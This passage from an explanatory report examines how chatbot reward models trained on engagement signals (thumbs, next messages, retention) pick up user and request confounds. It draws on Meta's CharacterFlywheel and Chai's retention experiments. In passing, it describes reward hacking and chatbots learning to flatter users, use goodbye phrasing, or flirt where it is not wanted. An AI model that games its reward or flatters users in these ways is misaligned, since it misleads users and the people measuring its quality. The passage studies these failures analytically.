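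The third test concerns who gives feedback. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers from UltraFeedback. They took 20,000 answers and counted one as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, so the true share of good answers was 62.5%. They then used a clustering program to sort the prompts into 18 topics and dropped the prompts it could not place, about half, which left 10,232 answers.

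In each topic, a satisfied user had a fixed chance of responding, between 2% and 12%. Dissatisfied users were 1 to 10 times as likely to respond as satisfied users, depending on the topic. Everyone who responded gave an honest verdict. Counting the thumbs without correction gave an estimate of 26.2% for how often the system was right, although it was right most of the time.

Inverse-probability weighting raised the estimate to 37.9%. Here the method gives more weight to feedback from topics where few users respond. This corrects for differences between topics, but dissatisfied users are still over-represented within each topic.

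A richer model allowed satisfied and dissatisfied users to respond at different rates in every topic, as they did in the simulation. Its estimate was 30.0%, further from the truth than the estimate from simple weighting, because the data could not determine the model's values.

Suppose that a topic has *n* answers, of which a share *q* is good, and that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at rates *r*₊ and *r*₋. The expected counts are

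thumbs-up = *n* *q* *r*₊ and thumbs-down = *n* (1 − *q*) *r*₋.

The company knows the number of answers, *n*, and the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but not the share of answers that are good or the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. If 1,000 answers get 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down, perhaps 60% of the answers are good, and 5% of satisfied users respond compared with 17.5% of dissatisfied ones. Or perhaps only 30% are good and 10% of users in both groups respond. Both explanations predict these counts, and collecting ten times as much feedback would not show which is right. The copied replies discussed earlier had the same problem.

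Another model avoided the problem by assuming that the two response rates were the same in every topic. This assumption made a definite estimate possible, but it was false. The model's estimate of 84.7% was wrong, despite a narrow 95% interval of 83.2% to 86.0%.

The best estimate came from adding rough knowledge of how often users respond. Morandi and Viswanathan set the richer model to assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with wide margins around both figures. In the example of 1,000 answers, these assumptions favour the first explanation over the second. The estimate rose to 54.8%, with an interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. When they repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates, the interval contained the true value every time.

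That success is partly due to a favourable choice of figures, since the 7% exactly matches the average response rate of satisfied users in the simulation. When the researchers removed the tendency of dissatisfied users to respond more, simple weighting was almost exactly right, and the informed model was 12.5 points off because it corrected for a bias that no longer existed.

A real company would have to estimate these figures. The paper suggests doing so from the overall counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, assuming that about half of all answers are good. But the resulting figures fit the counts exactly when quality is 50%, so they pull the estimate towards that value. The paper argues that the margins are wide enough to cover the error. It also mentions a safer option, which is to have people judge a small set of answers and compare the result with the estimate. If the company picks those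 answers at random, they serve the same purpose as Yahoo's random songs.

### Carrying the results over to retention

No experiment here used retention as its label. The Yahoo study is the only one in which real people gave all the ratings, and they were rating songs. The other tests used synthetic labels or GPT-4's scores. The thumbs simulation shows how well each method recovers GPT-4's scores, which may differ from the ratings users would give because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and answers like its own.

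The test with helpful and harmless goals most closely resembles the confounding in retention data, because it varies who writes which prompts. It probably understates the problem, since its models learned from two replies to the same prompt, while a model trained on a retention log also has to separate the reply's effect from the baseline return rate.

The thumbs simulation and retention data are biased in opposite directions. In the simulation, dissatisfied users give more feedback, while in a retention log, loyal users supply more than their share of the rows. If 62.5% of users were satisfied, as in the simulation, but each of them supplied three times as many rows as a dissatisfied user, the uncorrected estimate would be 83%, which is too high rather than too low. Correcting it as if dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to appear in the data would raise it to 93%.

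## What chat logs reveal about users, requests and replies

Real chat logs don't include correct answers, but an analyst can compare how well the context and the reply predict what users do next, separately and together. If the context alone predicts this almost as well as the two together, a reward model trained on that log can learn a lot about users and requests but may learn little about replies.

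### Predicting the next message

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) made this comparison using 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. The pairs come from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share from several chatbots, and WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for their logs.

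A language model sorted the users' messages by how they responded to the chatbot's reply. If a chatbot says that a museum closes at five, a user who asks how to get there is accepting the answer, one who asks "Are you sure?" is checking it, and one who writes that the museum's website lists six is challenging it. In about a quarter of the pairs of reply and message, the reply made no checkable claim or the user did not engage with it. Biswas and Lin call checking or challenging a reply "scrutiny", and it occurred in 28.7% of the other 368,644 pairs.

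The context variables were the topic of the opening message, its intent (asking for information, getting something done or expressing a feeling) and the turn number. Each reply was coded for eleven yes-or-no features, such as whether it contained a web address, a refusal, hedging words or a mention of research or experts.

Biswas and Lin measured the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the outcome occurred than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Because there were three possible outcomes, they calculated the AUC for each against the other two and averaged the results. They tested every model on conversations that were not in its training data.

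| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Eleven reply features | 0.551 |
| Topic, intent and turn number | 0.592 |
| Topic, intent, turn number and reply features | 0.603 |
| Topic, intent, turn number and which chatbot replied | 0.605 |
| All of the above | 0.615 |
| All of the above, plus reply length and whether any text was cut off | 0.621 |

The context predicted better than the reply features, though no model predicted well. Adding the context to the reply features raised the AUC by 0.052, while adding the reply features to the context raised it by only 0.011. The best score, 0.621, came from a model that also used the reply's length and which chatbot wrote it. That score can't be attributed to just the context or just the reply, because chatbots differ in both the replies they write and the users they attract.

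Both descriptions are crude. Three facts cannot represent a long conversation, and eleven features cannot measure how kind or correct a reply is. A program identified most of the features by matching word patterns, and when a person checked about 20 matches for each, 67% to 85% were right. A model given the full text of the conversation and the reply might show that the reply matters more.

The study's outcome also differs from whether a user comes back, since a devoted user may ask for a source and someone who accepts an answer may never return. Every pair needs a next message, so the study excludes everyone who read a reply and left, whose behaviour produces the negative continuation labels.

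Developers train reward models on users' next messages. *WildReward* (2026) built a training set of about 186,000 labelled replies from WildChat, and counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval. Topic could affect such labels considerably. Among longer conversations, Biswas and Lin found that 14.0% of those about technical help were in the top tenth for scrutiny, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. If the labels count challenges as disapproval, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to replies about writing.

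### Weak predictors with real effects

A reply can have a useful effect on whether a user returns and still be a poor predictor of it. Suppose that half of all contexts come from loyal users, who return 90% of the time on average, and half from casual users, who return 30% of the time. The chatbot gives a random half of each group a better kind of reply, which raises the chance of return by 5 percentage points, more than most product changes achieve.

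User type alone gives an AUC of 0.81, and reply type alone gives 0.53. Adding reply type to user type raises the AUC by 0.013, to 0.83. Biswas and Lin's gain from adding reply features is similar, at 0.011, so it does not show that replies hardly matter.

Rare features are especially easy to overlook. Refusals made up only 0.6% of the replies that Biswas and Lin analysed, so they could barely change the AUC, however strong their effect. Yet among people seeking information, a refusal was associated with a 17-point higher chance that the user would challenge the reply, after adjustment for topic, length and other factors.

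*ShareChat* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, found a similar pattern in the time users take to write back. The average wait rose steadily with the length of the chatbot's reply, up to a plateau, but length explained very little of the variation between individual waits. Waits also include time users spend on other things, such as eating lunch or going to a meeting.

The features of a reply can also predict a user's reaction more strongly than they influence it, because a reply contains information about the request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared prompts that led to praise with randomly chosen prompts. In LMSYS, a log from a website where people test chatbots against each other, the praised prompts were of lower quality and slightly more toxic. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and who encouraged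 it when it complied. In WildChat, the praised prompts were also slightly more toxic, but of higher quality. Compliance with a harmful request may therefore predict praise mainly because of who makes such requests, and how common those users are depends on the service.

Complete failures give the clearest sign in these logs that a reply can change whether someone returns. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that finds papers and writes reports on them. Among first-time users, 53% of those whose query worked came back, compared with only 10% of those who got an error. Errors may be more common for unusual requests or at busy times, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points.

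When Asta did produce a report, its quality made less difference. The return rate was 62.3% after reports that a language model judged high-quality and 54.7% after those it judged low-quality. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a researcher with a precise question may get a better report and also have more use for the tool. The evidence that good replies bring back more people than mediocre ones is therefore weaker than the evidence that broken replies drive newcomers away, but a reward model mostly has to choose between replies that work.

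### Lasting differences and the effects of earlier turns

Users who have just checked or challenged a reply often do it again. In Biswas and Lin's data, scrutiny was 25.5 percentage points more likely after an exchange with scrutiny than after one without. Catching one mistake may make a user suspicious of the next answers. Or some conversations may attract scrutiny throughout, because the user is sceptical or the chatbot is bad at the subject.

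Lasting differences between conversations can produce such a pattern on their own. Suppose that users scrutinise 60% of replies in half of all conversations and 10% in the other half, and that no exchange influences the next. A scrutinised reply then probably comes from a high-scrutiny conversation, where the next reply is also more likely to be scrutinised. Users would scrutinise 53% of replies that follow a scrutinised reply and 25% of those that follow an unscrutinised one.

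To separate the two explanations, Biswas and Lin compared each exchange with the average of its own conversation. The estimate fell from +25.5 points to −2.9, which would suggest that scrutiny makes further scrutiny slightly less likely. But this method is biased downwards in short conversations, because differences from a conversation's average must add up to zero, so an exchange above the average must be balanced by others below it. Among conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges, where the bias is smaller, the estimate was +3.9 points. Correcting for the bias in conversations with at least five relevant exchanges gave +7.6 points, but the correction is unreliable in conversations this short.

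Challenges were 24.6 points more common after a challenge than after acceptance. Shuffling the order of exchanges within each conversation reduced this difference to 18.3 points, so about a quarter of the repetition of challenges depended on the order of events. About a fifth of the repetition of checking did.

Conversations can differ even when the user is the same, since one person may question every line of a tax calculation but accept a birthday poem as written. Both methods may also miss some effects of earlier turns. If a bad first answer makes a user suspicious for the rest of the conversation, the analysis attributes the resulting high rate of scrutiny to the conversation rather than to that answer.

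Retention data has the same ambiguity over a longer period. Someone who opened an app every evening last week will probably open it tonight, but that may be out of habit or because last week's replies drew them in. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) includes this influence of replies in a formal model of conversation, in which each prompt depends on the chatbot's previous reply, so the context is partly a result of what the chatbot said earlier.

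Suppose the man who had a bad day at work gets a sympathetic reply on Monday and therefore writes more openly on Tuesday. If a model predicts his return from Tuesday's message, its prediction partly reflects the effect of Monday's reply. An analyst who attributed everything in the context to the user's loyalty would underestimate replies that take time to have an effect. But an analyst who credited the chatbot with the man's whole history of visits might be including a habit he already had.

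### Early variety and length of use

Researchers need several conversations from each person to study lasting differences between users. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed the first message of each of 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, whom they told apart by anonymised IP addresses. They separated what the user wanted from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me".

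Users had typically tried two to four kinds of wording within about five sessions, and they rarely added more, although they kept bringing new tasks. Zhu and colleagues then asked whether users who varied their wording more at the start went on to use the chatbot for longer.

They converted each wording into a list of numbers, so that a distance could be calculated between any two, with 0 for identical texts. A user's early variety, *d*, is the average distance between the wordings in their first three, four or five sessions. To relate it to length of use, the team fitted a survival model, which predicts the time until an event, in this case the end of a user's recorded activity:

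log *T* = β₀ + β₁*d* + σε.

*T* is the number of days of use remaining, β₀ sets the baseline, and σε is random variation. The model assumes *T* follows a Weibull distribution, which allows the risk of leaving to rise or fall over time. Because the model predicts the logarithm of *T*, a given increase in *d* multiplies the expected days by a fixed factor. For the first five sessions, β₁ was 5.70, so a rise of 0.01 in early variety multiplies the expected days by exp(0.057), an increase of 5.9%. The increase was 4.7% with three sessions and 5.6% with four. For scale, the distance between a user's consecutive wordings averaged about 0.1.

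Zhu and colleagues describe longer use as an effect of early exploration and recommend that chatbots show newcomers different ways of asking. But they also list as a limitation that the logs don't support a causal conclusion. This caveat is correct, because curious or committed users may both explore more and stay longer.

A small amount of confounding could produce the result. Suppose that variety has no effect on how long anyone stays, and that half of all users are curious and have an early variety of 0.12, while the other half have 0.08. If the curious users stay 26% longer because they find more uses for a chatbot, the model's estimate will be 5.9% more days for every 0.01 of variety.

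The survival model had no other predictors, so it could not adjust for the user's tasks, country or pace. Tasks are a plausible confounder, because the same study found that people word different kinds of request differently, especially when they want emotional support. Someone who brings a chatbot both code and personal problems will have more varied wording and more reasons to return. Identifying users by internet address could also add to the correlation, because the log combines people who share an address into one user with varied wording and a long history.

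Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out lasting differences between users when they examined whether early wording recurs. Users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The researchers suspected that some people are simply more polite, so they gave each user a personal baseline. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is also fixed for each user, so the comparison is still between different people. A person who is polite by nature would produce the same data as one whose early politeness became a habit. The researchers did not have even this partial control for length of use, because each user has only one recorded lifespan.

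Some evidence suggests that variety is more than a fixed trait. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording changed more than it had in their last sessions with the old model. This suggests that a product can influence how much people explore, but it doesn't show that exploring more makes them stay. A company could test whether it does by showing varied examples to a random half of its new users and comparing how long the two halves stay.

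Anthropic's *Economic Index* report (2026) examined how people learn to use its chatbot, Claude. Conversations with people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those with newer users, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country. Experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, but Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start and that dissatisfied users may have left before the study. Most of the difference remained after adjusting for the task, so a reward model given only the topic of a request would still miss much of what distinguishes long-standing users from new ones.

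### Comparing a reward model with its context

These studies suggest a check for any reward model trained on whether users return. The company trains a second model on the same rows and labels, but without the replies. This context-only predictor shows how well the system prompt, conversation history and user's message alone predict whether users return. The company then tests both models on users who were not in the training data.

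The test needs users who were not in the training data, because a model can learn to recognise individuals. Someone's favourite character, spelling mistakes or running jokes may identify them, and with a thirty-day retention label, every row from that person has the same value. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this problem in a model that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The AUC was 0.892 when recordings from the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, and 0.693 when each person's recordings appeared in only one set. Biswas and Lin kept each conversation in one set but did not do the same for each user, so their figures may be slightly too high for the same reason.

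A large drop of this kind is one of the warning signs listed in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026). Another is that the person's identity can be predicted from the model's input. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) points to a more direct test. In a chatbot log, the company could randomly shuffle the outcomes between users, keeping the same outcome for all of a user's rows, and retrain the model. The outcomes would then be unrelated to what anyone wrote or received. If the model still did better than chance on other rows from the same users, it would have to be recognising them.

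Even on new users, the AUC for a thirty-day label mainly reflects differences between people, because it compares a row from someone who returned with a row from a different person who did not. A reward model with an AUC of 0.80 may therefore be identifying loyal users rather than good replies. If the context-only predictor scores 0.79, nearly all of that performance can be achieved without using the reply.

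If the two models score the same, the company has no evidence that the reward model learned anything useful about replies. The reward model will still rank the candidates, but its ranking may be noise. A small gap is harder to interpret, because in the earlier example a response effect of 5 points produced a gap of only 0.013. The company can estimate the uncertainty in the gap by repeatedly resampling whole users rather than single rows.

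A large gap does not prove that the reward model has learned the effects of responses either. If the chatbot used a memory that neither model receives, a nickname in its reply may identify a long-standing user. This is the hidden confounding in the earlier causal formulas.

A reward model's ability to predict engagement accurately from the context alone is a problem when the company ranks replies across conversations, or when the model uses the type of request as a shortcut, as Meta's character team found with its own models. In other cases it is not necessarily a problem, because the effect of whatever the candidate replies share cancels out when the company compares them.

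The company should also run the comparison separately on the first message of each user's first conversation. No earlier reply can have influenced that message, so if the context-only predictor does well there, its success comes from who the users are, what they ask for and which character or version of the chatbot they chose. On later messages, its success may also partly reflect the effects of earlier replies.

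Finally, the company can keep the context fixed and replace the logged reply with another that the chatbot might have written. If the score hardly changes, the reward model is relying on the context. A large change shows that the reply affects the score, but the model may still have the direction of the effect wrong, like the model that gave higher scores to warm replies when plain ones brought more people back.

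## What Meta reported about its own engagement models

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al., March 2026) gives the most direct published account of such shortcuts. It lists four faults in the models Meta had trained on user behaviour. Those models predicted whether users would write again within minutes or react to a reply, not whether they would return a month later. But they learned from ordinary logs with one label per reply, so they could pick up the same patterns in users and requests.

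### Characters on Instagram and WhatsApp

The chatbot plays characters that people created in AI Studio, which Meta opened to the American public in July 2024. In its launch announcement, Meta (2024) gave examples such as a chef's guide to local dining customs and Sammy The Stress Ball, who helps people through a stressful work day. Creators could keep a character private or open it to anyone. In August 2026 Meta added that people could no longer create or edit characters, but existing chats would continue on newer models. *CharacterFlywheel* therefore describes an earlier system, which went through 15 versions between early 2024 and the spring of 2025.

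The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, and it measured two aspects. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user was active, and depth is the amount of activity among users who were active at all. The team objected to its behaviour models because they could reward something other than a good reply, and it judged replies largely by how engaging they were. Its list of faults does not address whether more engagement was good for the users.

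### Two kinds of score

The main score came from a model of annotators' preferences. Trained annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two alternative replies, and chose the more engaging one. A second set of models, which Meta calls user signal models, learned from production logs. Each of these classifiers predicted whether, after a given reply, the user would do one of the following:

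- write again within ten minutes
- react with a heart
- react with a thumbs-up
- react with a thumbs-down
- send written feedback on the reply.

The ten-minute limit makes the first label stricter than Chai's continuation labels. Someone who reads a reply and answers it hours later counts as having stopped, so more of the positive labels will come from people who chat in long sittings.

Nie and colleagues made the classifiers secondary because behaviour data remained noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control what annotators compared. For example, they filtered pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and number of emojis, so that the preference model would not learn to prefer replies just for being longer or having more emojis. Comparing two replies in the same context also holds the user and the request constant. They used only two of the classifiers, those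 for continuing and thumbs-up, to help select training data.

The annotators' preferences were also noisy. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A preference model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair matched 71% of the unanimous verdicts, while a baseline without this training matched 67%. On single verdicts, the model matched about 60% and the baseline about 59%.

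Nie and colleagues report that, in a small study, the two chosen classifiers correlated highly with the preference model. All of them tended to give higher scores to later versions of the chatbot, from version 7 to version 12. This agreement about the average quality of versions is weak evidence that the classifiers can tell a good reply from a bad one in a particular conversation. The team had also trained those versions to score well on the preference model, so the classifiers may have responded to the same changes in style. Version 12, the last in the rising trend, did not raise engagement in its live test.

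### Late reactions and friendly endings

*CharacterFlywheel* describes each of the four faults in only a sentence or two, and reports no error rates or ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure its effect). Nie and colleagues had access to the data and the models, and Meta had little reason to invent faults in its own system. The list is therefore good evidence that these problems occurred, though it provides almost no evidence about how large they were.

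One fault in the thumbs-up model came from delayed reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, but reacted to the concrete answer that followed, so the model favoured long answers over questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people ask a chef character what to cook tonight. The chatbot immediately gives 100 of them a recipe, and 15 tap thumbs-up. It asks the other 100 what they have in the fridge. Nobody reacts to the question, but 30 tap thumbs-up on the recipe that follows. Asking first doubles the number of people who approve. Yet in the training data the positive rate is 0% for the question and 15% for the immediate recipe, so a model trained on these labels will choose the immediate recipe.

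User selection does not cause this error. It would remain even if the chatbot chose at random which users to ask for feedback, because the thumbs rating is attributed only to the reply that received it.

Nie and colleagues found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A farewell can therefore receive approval that the earlier replies earned. The model then associates approval with the wording of farewells and may favor that wording in the middle of a conversation.

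Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's general assistant using a model that predicted whether a message would receive a heart. In their training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When they gave the heart predictor its highest weight in training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Versions trained with the predictor also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and one answered a greeting by telling the user that it had been nice chatting. OpenAI reported a related problem in 2025, saying that its thumbs data and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

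Comparing candidates in the same context does not remove either fault, because both concern features of the reply. A continuation label would probably err in the opposite direction, since people usually answer a clarifying question and rarely answer a goodbye. Meta used predictions of both behaviours to select training data, so the errors may have partly offset each other, but Nie and colleagues report no test of this.

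### A shortcut through the type of request

The remaining two faults concern the context. One is that the share of positive labels differed between types of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier could therefore predict many labels correctly by recognising the type of request, without judging the reply. This is selection by request, and also selection by user if different people make different types of request.

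Meta did not publish the rates, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a log contains 1,000 romantic role-play replies, 90% of them labelled positive, and 1,000 replies to image requests, 50% of them labelled positive. A context-only predictor scores every role-play reply 0.9 and every image reply 0.5.

The AUC compares each of the 1,400 positive rows with each of the 600 negative ones, which makes 840,000 pairs. In 450,000 of them the positive row comes from role-play and the negative one from an image request, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In 50,000 pairs the types are the other way round, and it ranks them wrongly. The other 340,000 pairs contain two rows of the same type with equal scores, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC is therefore

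(450,000 + 170,000) / 840,000 = 0.74.

Within either type every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

Now suppose half the replies to each type of request are better than the rest. In role-play, 92% of the better replies and 88% of the others get positive labels. For image requests, the rates are 52% and 48%. A second model takes as input both the type of request and whether the reply is one of the better ones.

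| Information given to the model | AUC, all rows | AUC, role-play only | AUC, images only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Type of request | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Type of request and quality of reply | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

As in the earlier example of loyal and casual users, learning about replies barely raises the overall AUC. Calculating the AUC separately for each type of request makes the improvement easier to see.

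A model would learn the shortcut first because it lowers the training loss much more. In this example, knowing the type of request reduces the average loss from 0.611 to 0.509. That is almost 70 times the further reduction from knowing which replies are better, which is only 0.0015. A large model with enough data can learn both.

Approval of Anthropic's Claude also varies with the kind of conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had such potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The topic may therefore explain some of the higher approval.

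If role-play raises the score of every candidate reply equally, it doesn't affect comparisons between replies to the same message. Both reinforcement learning methods that Meta used rely on such comparisons. Yet Nie and colleagues list the shortcut among their reasons for keeping the classifiers out of reinforcement learning. They say it invites reward hacking, in which a chatbot raises its score without giving better replies, but they do not explain how the chatbot could exploit a bias that all the candidates share.

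The classifier may use clues in the reply to recognise the type of request. If a user asks for a picture of a dog and one candidate reply is flirtatious, the classifier may treat the exchange as romantic role-play and give that candidate a score closer to 0.9 than to 0.5. Over many training steps, this could teach the chatbot to flirt with people who want pictures. Training could also magnify small, noisy differences between the candidates' scores, as explained earlier for GRPO.

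To remove the shortcut, the company would have to balance the labels within each type of request. Collecting equal numbers of each type would not be enough, since the example already has 1,000 rows of each. The company could give each positive role-play row a weight of one-ninth, so that the 900 positives count as much as the 100 negatives. The type of request would then no longer predict the label. The better role-play replies would still score higher than the others, at 56% compared with 45%, but these figures would no longer be the actual chances of a positive label. The correction works only for types the company has identified, so differences between casual and devoted users within role-play would remain.

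### Satisfaction in earlier turns

Nie and colleagues call the last of the four faults "confounding context". Their models relied too much on signs of sentiment or satisfaction in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest reply. If a user praises the last story and asks for another, a model may predict that the user will like almost any story that follows.

The user may be in a good mood because earlier replies were good, or because they are a cheerful person who praises whatever they read, which would be user selection. Nie and colleagues do not separate these two explanations.

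Meta's training method limited the damage this bias could do. The team held the conversation history fixed and trained the chatbot only on its next reply, so the chatbot could not raise its score by improving the user's mood earlier in the conversation. A chatbot trained on whole conversations could do this, and might learn to flatter users to get compliments from them.

In an earlier experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to rank two replies to a prompt when its training data has only one labelled reply per prompt. They took a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had not. The resulting model's accuracy was 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew.

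But the random choice gave every prompt an equal chance of a 1 or a 0, so the prompt alone could not predict the label, and the experiment left out the problem that Nie and colleagues later described. Real hearts are not balanced in this way. Han and colleagues noticed that hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, including personal writing and bonding with the AI. Their heart predictor had an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations, and some of that may come from recognising these kinds of conversation. They did not report the AUC of a predictor given only the context, which would have shown how much.

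Earlier turns can also influence the chatbot without going through the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis in the chatbot's replies rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of the conversation history. The reward model might still have given higher scores to an excitable tone, which tends to come with emojis, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of the history. Even so, the result gave the team a reason to clean up both the scores and the conversations used as training prompts.

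### Rules for the training mix

Meta's product generated far more conversations than the team could use, so the team had to select a subset. It first filtered the logs for safety and privacy, then removed prompts that were very similar to others. Removing similar prompts probably reduced the weight of some heavy users, because a person who sends the same greeting every morning produces many of them. The team then adjusted the mix of what remained.

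Meta required at least 10% of the samples to be first-turn conversations, because first impressions matter to new users. The rule also gives short conversations more weight, since every conversation has one first turn, whatever its length. In the earlier example of 90 conversations with 5 replies and 10 with 200, first replies make up about 4% of the rows. Raising their share to 10%, and drawing the other rows at random, would reduce the long conversations' share of the data from 82% to 77%. The rule helps more with judging first replies than this small change suggests, because first replies have no earlier turns that could reveal the user's mood.

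The team also allowed no character to supply more than 3% of the conversations. A character's instructions shape its replies, and its personality attracts a particular audience. If a flirtatious character with a devoted following supplied a fifth of the data, a model could learn to associate flirtation with engagement that was due to the fans' loyalty. The cap limits any one character's share, but fifty similar characters could still dominate the data. It also does little to limit individual users, since 3% of a million conversations is 30,000, more than one person is likely to have with a private character.

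The control on conversation depth comes closest to addressing heavy users. Nie and colleagues balanced short and long interactions so that training would serve both newcomers and "power user retention". They sampled some characteristics to match the original traffic and others to match levels chosen in advance, but did not specify which approach they used for depth. Matching the traffic would preserve heavy users' share of the data, while a fixed target could reduce it.

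None of the published rules limits the number of rows from a single user, so someone who starts many conversations with many characters can still be counted many times. The rules change how often each kind of conversation appears, but not how often its labels are positive, so the request-type shortcut remains. Nie and colleagues present them as rules for selecting post-training data in general, and do not say whether the classifiers were trained on data selected the same way.

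### Difficult prompts and low average scores

Meta's team also found an imbalance that did not come from engagement labels. To find difficult prompts for training the chatbot, the team used a common method: it generated several replies to each prompt, scored them with its preference model, and picked the prompts with the lowest average scores. Role-play and romantic prompts made up four times as large a share of this selection as of the traffic.

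The preference model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, so these prompts were not necessarily harder. Its scores for different prompts were also not directly comparable, because it was trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt. Using annotators' judgments instead of clicks and reactions therefore does not guarantee a balanced training set.

The team switched to choosing prompts whose replies had widely varying scores. Suppose four replies to a message late in a role-play score −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9, and four replies to an opening question score −1, 0, 1 and 2. The role-play message has the lower average, but the chatbot can learn more from the question because its replies range from poor to good. Lowering all four scores by the same amount does not change their variance, so the penalty for long conversations no longer affects the choice. Variance is still an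 imperfect measure of difficulty, because scores may also vary widely when the reward model is unreliable for that kind of conversation.

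## What randomised tests on live users show

A reward model can fit its labels closely and still pick replies that don't bring users back. A company can check this by letting the model choose replies for a random group of users and counting how many return. Chai published such a test in 2023, and it is still the clearest public evidence that engagement labels contain some information about the effects of replies.

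### Chai's thirty-day test

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to four versions of Chai's chatbot. All four used the same language model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), which the team had fine-tuned on novels. The baseline had no reward model. In the other three, a small reward model picked each reply from four candidates. These reward models differed only in the label they predicted: whether the user continued the conversation, whether the user accepted the reply without regenerating it, or whether the user did both.

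The table shows how each version compared with the baseline after thirty days.

| Label the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User continued | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User did not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Assignment was random, so differences in baseline return rates do not explain these gains. On balance, the replies that the reward models picked brought more people back.

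The percentages are relative to the baseline's retention, which Chai did not publish. If 10% of the baseline group was still active on day 30, a 30.3% improvement would mean that about 13% of the test group was still active, or three more users in every hundred.

The ranking of the labels is less certain than the gains. The paper doesn't specify whether its margins are standard errors or 95% intervals. If they are standard errors and the estimates are independent, the no-retry label (accepting a reply without regenerating it) beat the continuation label by about two standard errors. The combined label's lead over the no-retry label was less than one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

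Parts of the paper are also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results. According to its abstract, conversations up to 70% longer translated into a retention gain of more than 30%, but those figures come from different tests. The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

The improvement in retention grew over the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. This pattern fits a power law, in which users become less likely to leave the longer they have stayed, better than it fits an exponential. Irvine and colleagues infer that the share of users who stay falls exponentially and that a reward model slows the fall, but the relative gap between two exponential curves would grow faster than the logarithm. Survivorship, discussed earlier for long conversations, would produce a curve like the power law.

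### Longer conversations and returning users

The continuation label lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. The no-retry label barely lengthened conversations, yet its retention gain was twice as large.

This is partly because the continuation label is close to a measure of conversation length. A reply that ends in a question or a cliffhanger can draw one more message from a user who is losing interest, without giving them a reason to open the app the next day. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports a related difference in feedback from annotators who used its product. Session duration predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was a weaker and noisier signal. The company published no figures for this.

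In contrast, regenerating a reply usually reflects the user's opinion of that reply. A model trained to predict regeneration may therefore learn to avoid replies that put people off. Chai's tests with star ratings are consistent with this. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8% respectively, but one that predicted the full four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within its margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

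But that cannot fully explain the retention results. All three reward models in the thirty-day test reduced regeneration by about the same amount, and the continuation model reduced it slightly more.

A change in who stays could also hold down the average conversation length. Suppose 20 keen users with 40-message conversations and 40 casual users with 10-message conversations stay on the baseline version, giving an average of 20 messages. A better version makes every conversation 10% longer and keeps 20 more casual users. The average falls to 19.25 messages, although a third more people stayed and both groups talked for longer. Chai did not report conversation length separately for keen and casual users, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this contributed.

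### Real gains from confounded labels

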